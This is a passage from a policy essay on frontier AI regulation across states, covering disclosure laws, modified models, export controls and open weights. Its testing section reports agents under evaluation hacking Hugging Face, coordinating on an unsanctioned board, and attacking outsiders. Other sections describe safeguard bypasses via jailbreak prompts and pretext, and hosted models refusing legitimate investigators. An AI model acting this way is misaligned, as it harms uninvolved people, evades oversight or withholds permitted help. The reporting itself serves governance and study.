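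| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Required independent audits | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
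| Territorial limit | None on where the model is used | The company must develop, deploy or operate the model at least partly in New York |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

The penalties in California and New York are small for companies of this size. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could face an EU fine of up to $300 million, but at most $3 million for a repeated violation in New York. New York's legislature originally passed much higher maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the original bill would also have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created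 an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final act, like California's, relies on disclosure. Under either law, a company can generally deploy a model whose risk it considers acceptable if it reports honestly and follows its own framework.

The federal government has meanwhile tried to restrain the states. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes a White House order aimed at limiting state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. It is therefore only partly true that the United States, as a developer state, already legislates, because the laws come from three of its states and face some resistance from the federal government, which would have to sign a treaty.

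### Whom these laws protect

People abroad benefit from the American laws, mostly as a side effect. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, and the victims need not be Californian. A developer that writes its framework properly has to consider an attack on Nairobi as well as one on Los Angeles, and a safeguard trained into a model usually protects users in both. New York's law does not exclude foreign victims either, because its territorial limit concerns where a company builds or runs a model.

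But the developers owe their duties to American authorities. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* refers to threats "to the public" without specifying which public. Developers report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services or to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The reports to New York are confidential, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. If people are in imminent danger, the company must alert an appropriate authority, possibly a foreign police force, within 24 hours, but neither state's law requires a company to notify other governments routinely.

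If a frontier model caused a serious accident at a Kenyan hospital, Kenya's regulator could read the developer's published framework to learn how the company claims to test its models. But these laws would give the regulator no right to see the incident report, demand another test or seek compensation. The hospital could not sue the developer for breaking its framework, because only state officials can enforce these laws. Any claim would have to rest on a contract or on other law.

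### Experiments, established companies and national control

The American laws also illustrate the argument for regulatory experiment. California's legislators considered requiring annual outside audits from 2030, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the delay would give an auditing industry time to grow. The final law, SB 53, left audits out, but Illinois took up the idea. New York chose a much shorter reporting deadline than California. If a treaty drafted in 2025 had bound all three states, Illinois might have been unable to try audits. California's governor presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

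The results of these experiments will be hard to interpret because the same few companies have to obey all three laws. An audit for Illinois covers a company that also operates in California, so no comparable group of unaudited developers remains. A failed experiment may also injure people in countries that had no say in it. The value of experimentation is a reason to oppose detailed, uniform rules, but a much weaker reason to oppose a common minimum that each state could exceed. California's law already leaves room for such a minimum. It requires developers to explain how they use international standards, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the state must consider such standards when it reviews the law's definitions each year.

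Another fear is that a global regulator would protect today's leading companies. A hypothetical licence that costs $20 million would take 0.2% of annual revenue from a company that brings in $10 billion, and 20% from one that brings in $100 million. The smaller company could avoid one country's rule by moving, but it couldn't avoid a worldwide rule that way. The larger company would probably also have more say in writing the rule.

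Revenue thresholds like those in California and New York reduce this danger, though a company with little revenue can still build a dangerous model. Leaving matters to national governments would not keep large companies out of rule-making either. Newman (2026) argues in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* that private firms are already writing the rules of the AI era. Leicht's access deals could strengthen the same firms, since a country that has built a data centre for one developer has a reason to keep buying from it. Leicht wants contracts that let countries switch developers, but a small country may struggle to get them.

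The argument for national control is harder to answer. Frontier AI has military and economic value, and a government that lets foreigners decide how its companies train models gives up some of that value. A government can also argue that its own citizens should decide, through elections, how much risk to accept. Leicht, in *What AI Summits Are For* (February 2026), expects America and China to govern the technology themselves and to resist outside attempts to set the pace of its development. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that the head of the US delegation spoke against centralised control at the Delhi summit that month.

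Citizens of deployer states could make the same appeal to self-government, because they bear risks set by governments they cannot vote for. Leicht recognises this imbalance, and told 80,000 Hours that, by default, countries without frontier models "capture all the risk" while missing most of the benefits. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for grant applications, states the funder's belief that development is more likely to be safe if more democracies shape it. That belief offers little help if the developer states refuse to let them.

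Leicht could fairly reply that an unfair arrangement does not give the weaker side any power to change it. But some remedies would require a developer state to give up very little control. New York could let its new office share incident reports with regulators in countries that use the same model, under the same confidentiality rules. Those regulators could then warn their own hospitals and banks, and New York would still decide what its developers had to do.

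## Whether development can be separated from deployment

Leicht would leave development to the states that host it, while the five-premise argument supports common rules for it. Either way, regulators in different countries have to agree where development stops and deployment starts. This is easy enough when one company trains a model and others only use it. It is harder when a firm retrains someone else's model, a model becomes more capable while people are using it, a developer keeps a model for itself, or a model harms outsiders during a test.

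### Firms that modify someone else's model

An Indonesian company that downloads an open-weight model and trains it further does part of a developer's work. Wang and colleagues note that the company can do this without knowing how the original developer built the model, and that the original developer may not know what later firms will do with it. This makes it hard for either company to take responsibility for the finished model on its own.

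Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a firm that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

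The Commission chose a ratio because it takes more computation to retrain a large model than a small one on the same data. For many language models, training computation is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so if the number of parameters stays the same, a firm reaches the limit when it trains on a third as many tokens as the original developer.

AI Singapore trained Gemma 2 on another 200 billion tokens to make SEA-LION v3. That would have passed the limit only if Google had trained the original on fewer than 600 billion, and the smaller language models that the Commission gives as examples were trained on between 3.3 and 36 trillion. If only a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5, Cursor added about three times as much as the base model had used, which is nine times the limit. Cursor would then be the developer of a new model in the EU, assuming that it and the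 Commission count computation in the same way. The limit seems to give the right result in both cases.

A firm that cannot estimate how much computation was used to train the original model has a fixed limit instead, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it doesn't. For the 6 × 10²⁵ model, the fixed limit is a sixth of the limit for a firm that knows the figure, so a firm modifying that model can come under the rules sooner if the original developer keeps the figure secret.

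A firm that passes the limit usually has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model poses systemic risk, the firm must also notify the European Commission and take on the safety duties. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this will happen only in exceptional cases, and most fine-tuning will stay well below the limit.

Even a very cheap change can be dangerous. Researchers undid Llama 2-Chat's safety training for less than $200. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a firm that did this as a developer, but the firm could not tell that from the number. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, reads the guidelines as implicitly leaving the original developer responsible for other firms' smaller changes. An exception applies if the firm that modified the model sells it under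 its own name.

Hacker and colleagues proposed a risk-based test in 2024. A firm that removed safeguards or trained on biased data would count as a developer however little it spent, while a firm that did ordinary fine-tuning would not. They compared this with a Californian bill that set the threshold at $10 million spent on fine-tuning, which was clear but did not cover cheaper changes. Their own test would require every firm to check whether it had made the model riskier, which small firms might struggle to afford. A workable rule could keep the EU's numerical threshold for ordinary modifications and add a specific duty for anyone who removes safeguards.

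Control of the weights also matters. When a firm fine-tunes a model through the developer's hosted service, the developer still holds the weights, and the Commission may regard the developer as having modified the model. Under the AI Office's later guidance, operational control of the resulting model is also a factor, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

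An American developer can stay outside the EU's rules by clearly ruling out European use of its model. If a Singaporean firm then builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe, the Singaporean firm counts as the model's provider, even if it didn't change the model's weights.

None of this helps if the Indonesian company removes the safeguards, publishes the modified model and sells nothing in Europe. A treaty between the developer states would not bind the company either. Indonesia would have to forbid this, or the original developer would have to check before release how easily others could train the safeguards away. Only the second option, a duty on development, works when the modifier is anonymous.

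### Capability added at the time of use

A model can also improve without retraining if a deployer connects it to a web browser, a memory and software that lets it act, or if it reasons for longer. Samar Ansari of the University of Chester suggests in *Beyond Training* that an ability that normally requires 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model compensates by using more computation while answering.

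Compute thresholds exclude this extra computation, but in the EU the original developer must keep reassessing a high-risk frontier model throughout its life, including after updating it. The rules are less settled when a deployer turns a model into an agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps. The European Commission calls its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary".

Ansari asks what regulators could do at the time of use instead. The paper sorts twenty mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how useful each would be in different settings. Ansari thinks a single state could use sixteen of them, seven as central tools that it could write into law and nine in a supporting role. It could not yet use the other four, because no company offers them in a form that a law could require.

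An international agreement would have five levers and eleven supporting mechanisms. These are the eleven mechanisms that Ansari rates as a lever in at least one of the two settings:

| Mechanism | One state acting alone | International agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Counting each customer's use | Lever | Supporting |
| Checking customers' identity and tracing requests | Lever | Supporting |
| Licensing access | Lever | Supporting |
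| Filtering answers | Lever | Supporting |
| Limiting the rate of use | Lever | Supporting |
| Switching a model off | Lever | Supporting |
| Keeping a model's processing inside a territory | Lever | Lever |
| Proof from secure hardware of what a computer ran | Supporting | Lever |
| Signed records of an agent's actions | Supporting | Lever |
| Verifiable reports of capability tests | Supporting | Lever |
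| Monitoring use that is spread across several countries | Supporting | Lever |

States acting alone are best at enforcement, because they can give orders to companies on their territory, but verification and monitoring of what crosses borders work better when states act together. A regulator gains little from a cryptographic proof it must check alone, while regulators that agree on who checks such proofs can rely on one another's results. Ansari sees no useful role for a treaty in setting an agent's permissions or isolating its tools, because these depend on the details of each product.

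The twenty mechanisms do not fit a simple split between international development rules and national deployment rules, because all of them apply when someone runs a model and several work best internationally. This suggests that national deployment rules would need some shared systems to support them. States could set different rules on what a chatbot may say, but they would need to recognise the same proof of which model produced an answer.

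The count of sixteen overstates the power of most individual states. Ansari's evidence comes from four American providers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI), so a small deployer state would struggle to use most of these levers on them. The ratings are also Ansari's own judgement. A second rater checked only the technical readiness ratings for seven of the mechanisms, and agreed exactly on five.

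Open weights weaken these controls further, because nobody can cut off a customer who runs the model on their own computer. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a capable state that chose to evade the rules. For models like Kimi K3, a regulator therefore has to do much of what it can about later gains in capability before the developer publishes the weights, when the developer can still test the model with tools and plenty of computation.

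### Models that a developer never releases

A bank that uses a model to trade shares is deploying it, and so is a developer that trades shares with its own unreleased model, although no outsider ever gets access. A rule that begins at release would not cover the developer's use.

The EU covers part of the gap. The Commission treats a model as on the market if the developer uses it in an internal process that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that screens the developer's European job applicants would probably qualify. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A model used only to help design its successor might therefore be exempt, even if it is the company's most capable.

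Lawyers may read that exception more narrowly. Ansari cites an analysis in which the Act covers systems used inside companies, with few exceptions, but adds that the practical duties are still undeveloped. California and New York are clearer, since the risk summaries in their laws cover internal use.

Deployer states can do very little about a developer's internal use of its own models. Kenya's financial regulator could punish a foreign developer for using such a model to manipulate the Nairobi stock exchange, but it would have no local supplier to question and no product to withdraw, and it might not know that the model existed. Only the state that hosts the developer can readily ask what the company runs on its own computers, so internal use belongs with the rules on development, even though it is a kind of deployment.

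### Harm during testing

In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation by OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face over several days. They coordinated the attack on an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The agents were not working for a deployer, and no customer had asked for the attack.

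Agents also targeted outsiders that month in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, so the results are a poor guide to how often agents would do this in ordinary use, but they show that agents being tested can act against people who have no part in the test.

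Rules on deployment would come too late to prevent this kind of harm. The victims could be in any country, and nearly everyone agrees that a test should not attack strangers' computers. Under the five-premise argument, containing tests is therefore a good subject for common rules. These rules could require testers to justify any internet access and to monitor agents while they run. AISI has adopted both measures for its own cyber tests.

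A rule addressed only to developers would not have covered the British case, though, because AISI is part of a government and was testing models from two American companies. The duty has to fall on whoever runs the test, so both Britain and the United States would need to accept it.

Much of the evidence needed to investigate an incident stays with the developer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to rerun the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A foreign victim cannot demand any of this without help from the developer's home state.

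### Rules for companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), proposes regulating large developers as companies, which would avoid many of these questions. Their sample rule covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They leave open how strict the duties should be, from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

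Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers, because their models keep changing and a weakness in one system can spread to others. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a manufacturer's actions do not usually make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

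Under their approach, a regulator would not have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. The company would regularly report any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in the models it was training, storing or using, and would report big decisions in between. The rules could cover theft of research secrets, sabotage by staff, and groups of small models working together. Their example of a capable small model is OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, which outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding although its training probably used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

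This works well for models that a developer never releases and for tests that the developer runs itself. It is less useful when a deployer adds the tools that make a model dangerous, and it does almost nothing about a small firm that strips out safeguards for $200. Ball and Ramakrishnan recognise that dangerous capabilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to how states should regulate those models. They would at least spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure.

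They are more confident about catching companies that split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Banking and labour law already have tests for firms under common control, and there are so few frontier developers that the split would be easy to spot.

A spending limit would also be hard to apply across countries. A Chinese developer with lower wages and cheaper electricity might build a comparable model for much less than an American developer, so a $1 billion limit could cover the American developer but not the Chinese one. Rules that apply to companies still suit an international agreement in one respect, because it is usually clear which state has to supervise a company. California and New York already base their rules partly on the company, combining a compute threshold for the model with a revenue threshold for its developer.

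### Where each duty belongs

Even a somewhat arbitrary line between development and deployment can make most companies' duties clear. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise compute thresholds at length, but they accept that "the law uses proxies all the time". Hacker and colleagues regard developers and deployers as two ends of a spectrum and still use the distinction to allocate duties. EU product law has long treated a product as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type, and the one-third test applies the same idea to models.

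It is safer for the rules on development and deployment to overlap than to leave a gap between them. If a regulator wrongly classes Cursor as a deployer, some documents will be missing, but nobody has to check a powerful research model at all if it falls outside both sets of rules.

The duties themselves are easier to sort than the companies:

| Duty | Who can carry it out | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
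| Filter dangerous material out of the training data | The developer | Development |
| Protect unreleased weights | The developer | Development |
| Keep tests from reaching outsiders | Whoever runs the test | Development |
| Report on internal use | The developer | Development |
| Test a product in the local language | The deployer | Deployment |
| Compensate customers for a product's mistakes | The deployer | Deployment |
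| Check safeguards after a modification | The modifier, with information from the developer | Both |
| Detect misuse and cut off the user | Whoever hosts the model | Both |
| Report and investigate serious incidents | The deployer sees the harm, the developer can look for the cause | Both |

Some deployment duties also depend on what the developer or seller writes about the system. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes draft EU guidance on high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants. Under the draft guidance, a system counts as high-risk if the company presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not exclude high-risk uses. A seller whose instructions exclude hiring can therefore shift duties to an employer who uses the system for hiring anyway.

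Lawmakers can split the shared duties by giving each company its own part. Mayer Brown explains that the EU now bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and that companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A company may not sell a system for this purpose or without reasonable safeguards against it, and a deployer may not use a system to make such images. Because each company has its own duty, no one has to decide exactly where development ends. States could divide other shared duties in the same way, agreeing internationally on the safeguards that developers must build and letting each country decide how to punish people who misuse the model.

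## How one state's release decisions affect other states

Publishing a model's weights affects people everywhere, and withholding a model also affects people abroad, since foreign hospitals, companies and security teams may lose a tool they need. The five-premise argument is mostly about developer states that allow too much. Other countries had the opposite problem in June 2026, when the United States cut off a model that their people were already using.

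### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they were two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners, for defensive work in a cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing.

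Researchers at Amazon found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under export control law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic then needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

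Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions. The company's older models stayed available.

The order probably did not keep a dangerous ability from anyone. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If so, an attacker abroad could have done everything in Amazon's report with a Chinese model. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this finding, though. Mayer Brown, relying on press reports, describes a more serious worry, that the bypass gave access to the underlying model's full hacking ability. Anthropic denies that it did.

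In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) adds that the order left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 available to foreigners. GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, had succeeded more often in the same test, so the two companies' models were not equally capable. But the public never had Mythos 5, the version with few safeguards, because Anthropic had already limited it to trusted partners.

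The letter also rested on a new legal position. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had treated the remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. The letter depended on the department already having power over remote access, which a bill in Congress would have given it. One of the two provisions the letter cited concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the licence requirement covered every foreigner in every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the requirement.

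Export controls normally let a government treat allies and rivals differently, but this order did not. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes critics including Dean Ball, who found it absurd to bar Britons from the best American models while favouring the sale of advanced chips to China. Britain's AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, yet the order, as Mayer Brown describes it, would have covered the institute's foreign staff.

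On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter allowing certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic restored access to the model for some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The same day, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it would first give its new models to a small group of partners whose names the government knew.

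The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that 18 days had passed since the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Programmers in Nairobi and Berlin therefore got back a slightly more restrictive model, and their governments had no part in negotiating the terms.

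Anthropic also promised the US government early access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for government tests. It made no similar promises to other governments in that announcement, although it hoped the arrangement could become a template for global coordination. In a public statement reproduced in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick gave "America's leadership in AI" as one purpose of the review. Under the five-premise argument, a developer state would behave roughly this way, except that here the state may have been too strict for everyone else.

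### Reactions in other countries

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes three responses abroad. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights the day after the order and promised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese AI company, advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free from the risk of export controls.

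Graylin and Rosenwasser see all three announcements as responses to the order. This is plausible for the advertising, but training a large model takes more than a day, so Z.ai and Rio must have started before the order. The shift towards Chinese models was also already well under way. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on the OpenRouter marketplace, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. Low prices must explain much of this growth.

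These examples come from companies and one city, so they are weak evidence of what allied national governments concluded. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the order did lasting damage to users' trust worldwide. After the shutdown, Anton Leicht drew a similar lesson when he estimated the cost of a joint frontier model for the EU, Canada and Australia, though he did not expect governments to build it.

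Eighteen days without one model was probably a small loss for most foreign users, who could still use Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models. But they also learned that a hosted American model could disappear overnight, which matters more to a hospital or ministry choosing a system to use for years. That risk makes open-weight models more attractive, even when they are somewhat worse.

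### What published Chinese weights give other states

A country that downloads a model's weights can run the model on its own computers, adapt it to local languages, and keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government later decides. Sharma (2026), though otherwise sceptical of Chinese models as a route to independence, accepts in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that this control is real. No supplier can switch off a downloaded model the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5.

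Many governments already depend on open-weight models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of which are language models. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose how they build their models, 17 start from scratch, 19 start from an existing open-weight model, and four do both, so more than half use weights that somebody else published. Some Southeast Asian projects deliberately use both American and Chinese models, as AI Singapore has done.

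Open weights released in one state can also help defenders in another when hosted models refuse their requests. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives an example from July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another American company, during a test. Hugging Face's security team had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. It first used frontier models through commercial services, but they rejected requests that contained real attack commands, apparently because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The team finished the work on its own computers with GLM-5.2, which a Chinese company had published a month earlier.

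One case cannot show how often this happens, and Commey points out that nobody ran a controlled comparison. Providers could also give identified investigators a mode with fewer refusals. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted open-weight model ready.

Lower prices are another benefit. Commey cites AISI's estimates for a long simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens. At advertised prices, it would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, excluding staff and the cost of repairing what a test finds. At DeepSeek's price, a small company could test its own network far more often, but a criminal could also attack other people's networks more often.

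### What those weights expose them to

A state that never downloads a Chinese model may still suffer from its release, because an attacker anywhere can run it without supervision. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that developers share no common standard for when they may publish weights. One company can publish a model after very little testing even if another has judged a similar one too dangerous to publish, and the people at risk have no say in either decision.

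American releases have the same effect in the other direction. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbade military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite reports that people in China used them for military purposes.

Attackers can also use models hosted in another country. Cody describes a case that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which a group backed by the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty companies and government bodies. Anthropic estimated that the tool did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers got past its safeguards by pretending to be a security firm. Because Anthropic hosted the model, it could detect them, but evidently only after the attacks had begun.

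Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which ordinary further training had this effect, and standard tests often missed it. An education ministry that trained a Chinese model on local schoolbooks could weaken the model's safeguards without noticing.

Sharma is more concerned about dependence. The weights are free, but a country also needs chips, data centres, trained engineers and eventually a newer model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, more than many hospitals and small ministries have. The "sovereign" AI system that Malaysia announced in 2025 consisted of DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips. The government withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure, so Malaysia turned out to depend on both China and the United States.

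Sharma compares this with telecommunications. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit for a national network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia later had to bring in Huawei as a second supplier to recover some bargaining power. American networks also had trouble ending their dependence on Chinese equipment. The approved cost of replacing it reached $4.98 billion, and the work was unfinished after six years.

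The comparison has limits, some of which Sharma recognises. Anyone can copy a weight file, unlike a telephone mast. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter is not yet locked in. It becomes more dependent if its software, adapted models and staff's skills work only with one supplier's products. The think tank Centre for Future Generations likewise warns Europeans that adopting Chinese weights uncritically would replace one dependency with another.

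The American government may also restrict use of these models outside China. In September, Sharma reported that it was considering sanctions on Moonshot and an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations objected to broad restrictions on open models in a letter published as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They conceded, however, that developers lose control of weights after releasing them. An analysis in Just Security predicts that shutting down American open models would push other countries towards Chinese ones. If the US restricted hosting of Chinese models, a Kenyan company that rents K3 from an American hosting firm could lose access to it, even though the weights remained public.

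### How long an advantage lasts

A state that withholds a model delays others only until they can get something similar. Recent estimates of that delay range from about three to seven months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka compared open models with the best public closed ones on general benchmarks. The best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

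AISI's July estimate of the lag in cybersecurity, which Commey reports, was four to seven months, down from six to ten months in tests between January and September 2025. The July estimate relies partly on a handful of long simulated attacks. The two organisations used different tests, so their different ranges do not show that the lag grew between July and October.

Averages like these can mislead in a particular case. If Anthropic's tests were right, foreigners already had the ability described in Amazon's report, and the order delayed nobody who wanted to misuse it. Fable 5 may have been months ahead in other hacking abilities, in which case 18 days would have been a real but short delay. The estimates also cover only models that the public can use. OpenAI identified an unreleased research model as the main driver of the Hugging Face attack, and no public comparison shows how soon an open-weight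 model will match it.

A three-month lead is enough time to fix some software before attackers get an equally good tool, but not nearly enough to negotiate a treaty or, for most governments, to replace the old systems in their hospitals. The lead would probably grow if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, a step their government has begun to consider.

### China's draft export controls

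In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, saw the balance between these goals as unresolved, since the Chinese government admits that development and security can conflict but insists on both. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) mentions a July news report that officials had talked with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

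On 16 October two Chinese ministries published a draft list of new export controls. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 23 of the 40 additions concern AI. China would require a licence for some exports and ban others, including the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or core government work.

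Rong Zhihui (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Chinese news magazine, sets out when a large model's core technology would need one. Any one of these conditions is enough:

- training used at least 10²⁶ operations;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters;
- its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

This covers more models than South Korea's rule, which requires three conditions to hold at once. The ranking condition can also include small but very capable models, which compute thresholds can miss. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the size limit but qualifies on its ranking.

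However, the draft exempts technology that is already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Rong concludes that the published versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would therefore escape any real restriction. ERNIE 5.0 would still be restricted because it has more than two trillion parameters and its weights are private.

The draft also does not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A Kenyan bank could therefore use ERNIE 5.0 over the internet without a Chinese licence, but the developer would probably need one to install the model in the bank's own data centre. A developer would also need a licence to sell the technology abroad, license it to a foreign company or transfer control of its business to foreigners.

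That last case had just happened with Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China. It moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. In April 2026, Chinese regulators ordered the parties to cancel the deal. The commerce ministry says the new controls are partly meant to prevent misuse, such as software that writes and alters malicious code by itself. Rong's account of Manus suggests that keeping valuable technology under Chinese control is at least as important.

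It is less clear whether a developer needs a licence to publish a model for the first time. An unpublished model is not in the public domain, and the ministry promises simplified licensing for open-source exports, so a developer may need permission before publishing restricted weights. China could then review each release, and the supply of new models to other states could stop. If first publication needs no licence, a developer who may not install a model in one foreign bank could still make it available to every bank in the world by publishing the weights.

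Public consultation closed on 15 November. Exporters must meanwhile register certain transfers until the final rules take effect.

### Why export controls do little to published weights

The American and Chinese controls differ most on hosted models, and neither country's rules do much about weights that are already public:

| Control | Using a hosted model from abroad | Sending private weights abroad | Weights already published |
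|---|---|---|---|
| US rule of January 2025, which the government chose not to enforce | Not addressed | Covered if training used at least 10²⁶ operations | Excluded |
| US order of June 2026 | Licence needed for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Licence needed for the same two models | None existed for these models |
| China's draft of October 2026 | Not covered | Licence needed for restricted models, some exports banned | Exempt |

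This account of the exclusion in the January 2025 rule relies on a summary by the law firm King & Spalding. Both governments had practical reasons for such exclusions. An export control works when officials can identify an exporter who sends an item to a foreign buyer and find a point at which to stop it. With a chip, this is usually easy. But once a developer has published a model's weights, a student in Brazil can copy them from a server in Germany without the developer or its government taking part.

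Cody compares this with encryption. In the 1990s, American officials treated strong encryption as a munition and investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann over the spread of his email software. By 1996 the government had moved most commercial encryption to lighter controls, because it could not stop published mathematics from spreading. In 2013, a group of 41 countries tried to control intrusion software, but their terms were so vague that they also covered legitimate security testing, and the Commerce Department withdrew its own version of the rule.

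A developer can keep weights private for years if nobody steals them, and a government can order it to, so Cody goes too far in concluding that control over model files is unfeasible in general. Running a very large model also takes equipment that is harder to copy than a file. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can work at the right chokepoints. For K3, one such point was the eleven days before publication, and the supply of chips to run it may be another. But chip controls do little about small models, and they would hold back the hospital that wants to run K3 for its patients.

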